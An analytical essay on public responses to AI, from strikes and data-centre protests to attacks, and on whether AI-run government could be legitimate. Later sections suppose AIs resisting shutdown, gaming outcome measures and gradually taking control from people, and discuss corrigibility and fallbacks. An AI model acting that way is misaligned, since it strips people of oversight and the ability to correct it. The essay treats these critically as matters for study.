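ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which one in five people thought AI would lead to civil unrest, and 57% expected widespread unemployment. The unrest figure reflects what people expect of others and shouldn't be read as a forecast, since someone who expects a riot may not intend to join it, and the public has no special knowledge of when riots happen. Many respondents also supported measures that a parliament could enact. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and more than half supported a tax on firms that replace workers with AI, to pay for retraining.

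Workers who have fought automation recently have mostly acted through their unions. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike over pay and automation. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but their union kept negotiating until January for limits on new machinery. This suggests they wanted a say over the machines as well as higher pay, although having that say would also help protect their future wages.

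Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, has been more widespread. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, reported in 2025 that American projects worth $18 billion had been blocked and others worth $46 billion delayed amid local opposition. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy, so many would object to a data centre whatever its computers did. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after crowded public meetings. Acting together had helped residents win the vote, but the developer then pressed on without the city.

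The issue has also reached elections. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres featured heavily. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backed a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The spending suggests that these donors think elections still matter to AI, but it doesn't show how many voters had AI in mind.

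Some people have turned to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors said the man police arrested was carrying writings about the danger of AI to humanity, which suggests he feared something larger than losing a job. The same month someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Nobody was hurt in either attack. Crowds have also burned driverless taxis, but the best-known case, in Los Angeles in June 2025, happened during protests against immigration raids, and the taxis may just have been easy targets.

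### Closer to ordinary politics than to revolt

So far the response to AI looks mostly like ordinary politics. People have gone on strike, packed council meetings and voted, and very few have carried out attacks. Nothing resembles the autumn of 1830, when groups of labourers broke machines in hundreds of villages.

This calm is weak evidence of what would happen if AI replaced people quickly. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing machines took away most of a labourer's winter earnings, in places where nearly everyone did the same work. AI has not yet done anything like that to a whole region. People today also have votes, legal unions and unemployment benefits, which English farm labourers lacked. These protections make violence less necessary, as long as they keep working. Strikes, for example, would have much less force if nobody needed the strikers' work.

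Withdrawal may be more common than it appears, because newspapers report riots but a clerk who stops voting after a machine replaces her is rarely recorded. The European robot study found less political confidence among people most exposed to automation, and the petition experiment found that almost no one who promised to act did so. Neither result proves that people have given up, since exposed workers may still vote despite doubting themselves, and the petitioners may have been busy.

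People who first respond through ordinary politics can also withdraw later. A former steelworker may vote for a party that promises to bring back his job, which means he still thinks somebody can. If the party wins and the mill stays shut, he might try another party, join a more violent movement or stop voting. The robot studies don't follow the same people from one election to the next, so they can't show which he would do.

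## Could a society run largely by AI be stable and legitimate?

Suppose AI systems set taxes, ran hospitals and settled planning disputes, and elected politicians still met but approved nearly everything the systems proposed. Such a society might be stable for a long time, because people obey governments for many reasons besides having a say. Its stability would not show whether the systems had any right to decide.

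### Why people might accept an AI in charge

For most of history people lived under a God or an emperor they could not choose or remove, and many of their societies were orderly. A capable and benevolent AI might even have some advantages over those rulers. For example, a farmer could ask it why he had less water this year and get an answer in seconds. If it also shortened hospital queues and prevented famines, people might support it for its results, as many Chinese people seem to support the Communist Party.

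There is some evidence that machines already meet some of the needs that religion meets. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as a cure for an illness, and need it less once technology provides that help. They combined surveys of about two million people in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019. The importance of religion fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots but hardly changed in countries with few.

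They also followed tens of thousands of New Zealanders. People whose jobs involved much more programming than average had 45% lower odds of believing in God. Programming was a crude stand-in for exposure to AI, since few programmers worked on AI in those years. Unbelievers may also be more likely to become programmers. In a smaller group who had answered at least six surveys, a change in the same person's exposure lowered the odds of belief by only about 2%.

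None of this shows that people would accept an AI as a ruler, and Jackson and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to doubt it. They think automation makes *humans* seem able to do things that once required a god. In one of their smaller studies, 76 business executives left a one-day seminar on AI more convinced that automation gives people superhuman abilities. Someone who stops praying for that reason has, if anything, come to believe more in human control rather than put a machine in God's place. Compensatory control theory would predict that people who feel powerless lean on a competent AI, but the theory's best-known experiment failed to replicate, so that prediction has little support.

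In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of European respondents supported giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Two-thirds of Spaniards were in favour, while 69% of Britons were against. Some of this support probably reflects contempt for politicians more than faith in software, and a parliament with a few algorithms would still be mostly human. Voters were much less keen in Britain's 2024 general election, when a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to follow policies that voters worked out with a chatbot. He got 179 votes out of more than 50,000.

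### Makers, owners and someone to blame

Unlike a god, an AI that governs has human makers who can be accused of crimes. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement and said that this would make government contracts free of corruption. Three months later, prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations were about the agency's contracts, not Diella's decisions, but they gave Albanians who had hoped for an incorruptible minister good reason to wonder whether its makers were honest. Diella's title also meant less than it seemed to, because the decree that created the post made Rama responsible for it.

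People blame humans when an algorithm fails. In 2020, after the pandemic closed exam halls, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. Students protested outside the education ministry, and the government dropped the results within four days. The head of the exams regulator resigned, and the ministry's top civil servant lost his job. In this respect an AI resembles Hirschman's planned economy, in which people who miss out suspect that somebody arranged it, as they could with a water allowance but not with a drought.

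In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) conclude that an AI has only borrowed legitimacy, which comes from the institutions that use it and from its reputation for being neutral and efficient. They call this legitimacy brittle because an AI cannot apologise or promise to reform, and one notorious failure may destroy trust in it and damage the institution behind it.

But another of their cases suggests that such systems can survive failure. A British system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims. The government paused parts of it after public criticism but otherwise kept the same approach. Many A-level students were angry at once and could argue their case well, whereas people on benefits received their letters one at a time and had little political influence. Failures may therefore threaten AI rule mainly when they affect many people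 at once, or people with political influence.

People might also turn against AI rule if they found they could not undo it. British participants in the vignette experiment by Wuttke and colleagues reacted badly to a tax office that could no longer work without its AI. But a system that looks permanent might win more acceptance than one people still hope to remove. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told some participants that lower speed limits would definitely come into force and others that they probably would. Those who thought the change was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who saw a chance that it would fail liked it less. Slower driving is a small sacrifice, and nobody knows whether people would accept the loss of elections in the same way. If they did, an AI government would be most at risk while people still thought they could remove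 it.

### Do people trust AI most where they can check it least?

People may trust an AI's authority most in the matters where they are least able to check it. If so, AI rule would be both more stable and more dangerous. This is a conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Suppose an AI is wrong about 5% of train times and 20% of questions about bringing up children. A father who asks it 100 questions of each kind will discover the five wrong train times when he gets to the station, but he may never discover any of the 20 bad answers about his daughter. He could end up trusting the AI more on the subject where it makes more mistakes. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. People would not react this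 way to a system whose mistakes they never discovered.

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, expects people to treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as infallible and stop questioning it, which he calls a "technocratic theocracy". He points out that nobody double-checks a cheap calculator when it multiplies two five-digit numbers. He offers no data, and the calculator example fits his argument poorly, since anyone who doubts the answer can check it on paper. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes, people's trust in machines depends mostly on their experience of using them, and people understand fairly well what a calculator can and cannot do.

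Research on how people rely on AI is mixed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a study in which many Indian users treated AI judgments as correct and safe regardless of the stakes, and an experiment in which people who followed an AI's advice without scrutiny made worse decisions. This shows that some people trust AI without checking it, but not that they trust it because they can't check it. Other findings count against that hypothesis. In 2019 Noah Castelo and colleagues reported that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, where it is hardest to say whether the answer was right. The participants who read about a tax office with a secret system that could not be explained also trusted their government less.

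People who grow up with such a system may behave differently. *Limits of Truth* argues that humanity has dealt before with authorities it could not check, and that it built lasting institutions around them, such as oracles and priestly colleges. Greek cities consulted the oracle at Delphi for centuries. But human priests interpreted what the oracle said, and citizens then argued about what to do. An AI that gave clear orders and carried them out would leave much less room for interpretation and debate.

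### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

An AI government that everyone obeyed could still be illegitimate in the normative sense. The philosopher John Danaher gave one reason in a 2016 article on "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argued that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms increasingly make public decisions in ways that allow neither, so he concluded that growing reliance on them threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions are good. He doubted that people would refuse such useful systems, or that human reviewers and technology that made people cleverer would completely solve the problem.

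Hardly anyone understands how a central bank sets interest rates, yet most people don't consider central banks illegitimate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes this case from government by an AI far beyond human understanding. Members of parliament can question the bank's governor, hire their own economists to check his answers, see whether inflation hit the target, and replace him if it didn't. If his explanations are poor, the other checks still work. Rost thinks all these checks would fail together with such an AI, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance for themselves.

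Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people have no access to from reasoning that no human could follow. If a company keeps its software secret, a court or a parliament could order it to publish, but publication would not help if no human could follow the reasoning. A patient citizen can read a judge's 200-page ruling, but if an AI governs well because it thinks in ways people can't, making it explain itself fully might remove the advantage it was chosen for.

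The American philosopher David Estlund's objection would apply even to an AI that explained itself perfectly. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argued that knowing best does not give someone the right to be in charge. A nutritionist at a dinner party may know exactly what the other guests should eat, but this does not entitle her to take away their plates. Estlund accepted that some people know more about politics than others, but he thought that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

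An AI might weaken this last step by building up a record in government that is as hard for reasonable people to dispute as computers' superiority at chess. But politics, unlike chess, has no agreed rules about who has won. Suppose an AI can predict to the pound what a new pension will cost, and how many old people it will keep warm. A young couple saving for a house and a retired miner could both accept all its predictions and still disagree about whether to pay for the pension. Being better at prediction doesn't give the AI, or anyone else, a right to settle that disagreement.

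### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, another Irish philosopher, has an objection that doesn't depend on who knows best. He thinks people are free only if nobody *could* interfere with them at will. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him go where he likes and never beats him. The slave still has to hope that the master's mood will last, and Pettit considers him dominated even when nobody interferes with him.

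Rost applies Pettit's objection to AI, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people if they had no effective way to challenge and constrain it. The objection doesn't rule out all government by software, because Pettit accepts that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. An AI could run a pension system without dominating people if voters could change its rules and have the changes take effect.

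*Digital Domination* (2025) reports a reply by the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argued in 2022 that rule by algorithm could protect people from domination better than rule by humans does. This is somewhat plausible. A housing official can move his cousin up the waiting list or punish a tenant who was rude to him, while software that applies a published rule to everyone would do neither. However, somebody can usually change the software. If the tenants have no control over that person, they are still dominated, but by someone more distant than the housing official. If nobody can change the software, the tenants have nobody to appeal to, a condition that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls "governance by no one".

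### Could good results be enough?

The best defence of AI rule is probably that good results matter more than these objections. If an AI government would save a million children whom a human one would let die, a parent might reasonably not care whether it passed Pettit's test. Some philosophers think a government is legitimate to the extent that it produces just results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held a more limited view, that an authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. Similarly, a sailor can rely on a good chart without knowing how anyone measured the seabed.

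Rost takes this defence seriously but thinks it leads to a regress. To know that the results are good, people need to measure them independently. A very capable AI could learn to improve the measurements without improving what they are supposed to represent, for example by shortening hospital waiting lists through stricter rules about who may join them. People would then need to know whether they were using the right measures, and they might be able to find out only from the AI.

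The regress is a problem, but a smaller one for the results that matter most, because people don't need an economist to notice that their children are hungry or that a war has started. It would be much harder for them to know whether another government would have done better, or whether the AI was taking risks that would become visible only in thirty years. Good results could therefore justify deferring to the AI a good deal on matters where people can see the outcome fairly soon and try something else if it is bad, but not handing over the power to try something else, since nobody could then act on a bad result.

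The Polish economist Jakub Growiec has sketched several futures in which AI makes the decisions. In one, machines take control suddenly and violently. In another, people choose to give up some control, and the AI leaves them the decisions that matter least to its goals, then gradually reduces these or takes them all at once. In the only version he considers good, the AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and does that. He can't describe a realistic path to this outcome, and he suspects, though he can't prove it, that people would not want to lose control, even to an AI that served them well. If he is right, that future couldn't last, because an AI that faithfully did what people wanted would have to give control back.

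### Appeals

People would be justified in believing in human control only if it were real. Several measures might help preserve that control, but a measure can make people feel better without changing anything, as when people in the scheduling experiment were consulted after the decision had been made. A useful test of each measure is whether it has ever changed a result.

Appeals can change decisions, at least for the people who make them. According to the health research group KFF, American patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of treatment refusals by private Medicare insurers in 2023 and won, fully or in part, about 82% of those appeals. That is roughly ten reversals for every 100 refusals. The high success rate suggests that many of the patients who didn't appeal would also have won.

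Sometimes a legal challenge changes the whole system. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from people on benefits, on the false assumption that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful, and it eventually repaid or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion of debts. That concession came three years after the scheme began, even though Robodebt used simple arithmetic that lawyers could challenge.

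A court can do less when it can't see how a system works. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that a judge had sentenced him based partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose makers kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence, though the program's workings remained secret. It ruled that judges could keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limitations.

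Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that rights to contest decisions would only delay the loss of control. In his simulation, people's ability to govern declines past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without such safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the assumptions he built into the model, but his reasoning applies to any appeal system. An appeal needs somebody who can tell that the original decision was wrong, and fewer and fewer people could do that if every tribunal relied on the same AI as the pensions office.

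### The ability to switch back

England could abandon its A-level algorithm in four days because teachers had already submitted their own grades for students. If schools had stopped grading students years before, ministers facing the same protests would have had nothing to replace the algorithm with.

A fallback has also worked in a real emergency. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They needed equipment that people could still operate manually, and staff who knew how. A country that wanted to be able to switch off its AI systems would have to pay for both every year, even though the spending would look like waste whenever nothing went wrong.

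Time limits could make switching back routine. Rost compares this with ancient Rome, where the Senate could put a dictator in charge during an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement lasted for centuries because other powerful Romans would have punished a dictator who stayed on. It failed when Sulla and then Julius Caesar had armies that nobody could stop.

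An AI that could resist removal would be more like Caesar. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has reason to resist, and Rost notes that nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system far more capable than people. Regular practice at switching back to human control would therefore be most useful before such systems exist, when people could still fix the problems a failed test reveals.

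### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of ordinary people hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. Its effect depends on what the government and voters do with them. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended that the country legalise abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In British Columbia, an assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters later supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the province kept its existing system.

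In March 2024 Taiwan's government consulted about 450 citizens on online fraud and false information, including adverts that used AI to imitate famous people. That July parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who their advertisers were. The government was already under pressure to act on these scams, so the law might have passed without the consultation.

Anthropic ran a more direct test in 2023. It trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for the test, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and was about as good at language and maths. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of a model it sold. The public's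 choices changed how a model behaved, but the company decided which of them to keep. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes taking that decision away from companies by having the public write the constitution for AI systems and special courts interpret it, which no country has tried.

### Limits on the pace of development

Public limits on how fast a technology develops have sometimes held. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT because residents feared them. A board of local people with no expertise in the field, among them a nurse and a former mayor, spent months questioning scientists. It recommended that the work go ahead under stricter safety rules than the national ones, and the council made those rules law in 1977. The laboratories obeyed, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

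One city could do this because the experiments took place in a few known buildings and the scientists wanted to stay. Limits on AI would have to bind rival companies and countries. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere bound some rival countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped such tests, and radioactive fallout declined, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing for years. But other countries could detect a nuclear explosion from far away, and it is much harder to tell from outside what a company is training in a data centre.

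Unofficial pressure on AI has achieved less. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, but no leading company announced that it would. Rost notes that more than 133,000 people signed a later statement on superintelligence, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Neither the statement nor the debate placed a limit on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work later that year, but they could resume it whenever they chose, so we can't infer much from the pauses about whether the public had any control.

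### May a government reassure people about control they have lost?

Suppose a prime minister learns that her government can no longer change what its AI systems do, and that the public hasn't noticed. She might be tempted to say humans are still in charge. If belief in human control keeps the country calm, the lie could prevent a panic. Almond and Verba thought democracies already depend on a partly mythical belief of this kind, and Smilansky defends leaving people's illusions about free will in place.

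Smilansky's case is different, though, because on his view there is no free will to recover, whereas citizens who have lost control of a pension system might get it back, and the lie would make that less likely. The government could also no longer claim their consent, since people who agree to an arrangement because of a lie about what it is have not really agreed to it. The prime minister would be a poor judge of whether the lie was necessary, because it would save her from explaining how she lost control.

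Reassurance can also damage the trust it is meant to protect. In 1990, when the British were worried about "mad cow disease", the agriculture minister John Gummer fed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. A public inquiry found that ministers had believed what they said about the risk but had been too anxious to prevent an overreaction. It also found that the public felt betrayed. People would presumably feel more betrayed if they learned that their government had known its reassurances were false.

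Some reassurance is honest even though its purpose is to calm people. In October 2008, with banks failing around the world, Angela Merkel told Germans that their savings were safe. There was no run on the banks, so the savings were safe. Her statement helped make them safe, and it would still have worked if every saver had known why she was making it. A false claim to control an AI system is different because it works only if people don't know why it is being made.

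Brief secrecy may sometimes be justified. If a government found a dangerous fault in the system running its power grid, it could reasonably keep the details secret for a few weeks while engineers fixed it, as software companies do with security flaws. That would not justify keeping them secret after the repair, or telling parliament that there was no fault.

Telling the truth is hardest to justify if people have lost control for good, because it might bring only despair and perhaps futile violence. Doctors once hid fatal diagnoses from their patients for similar reasons. Most have stopped, partly because dying people still have decisions to make. People who could no longer change their government could also still decide where to live and whether to have children. The prime minister could also be wrong that nothing can be done, and if she tells the truth, millions of other people can look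 for something she has missed.
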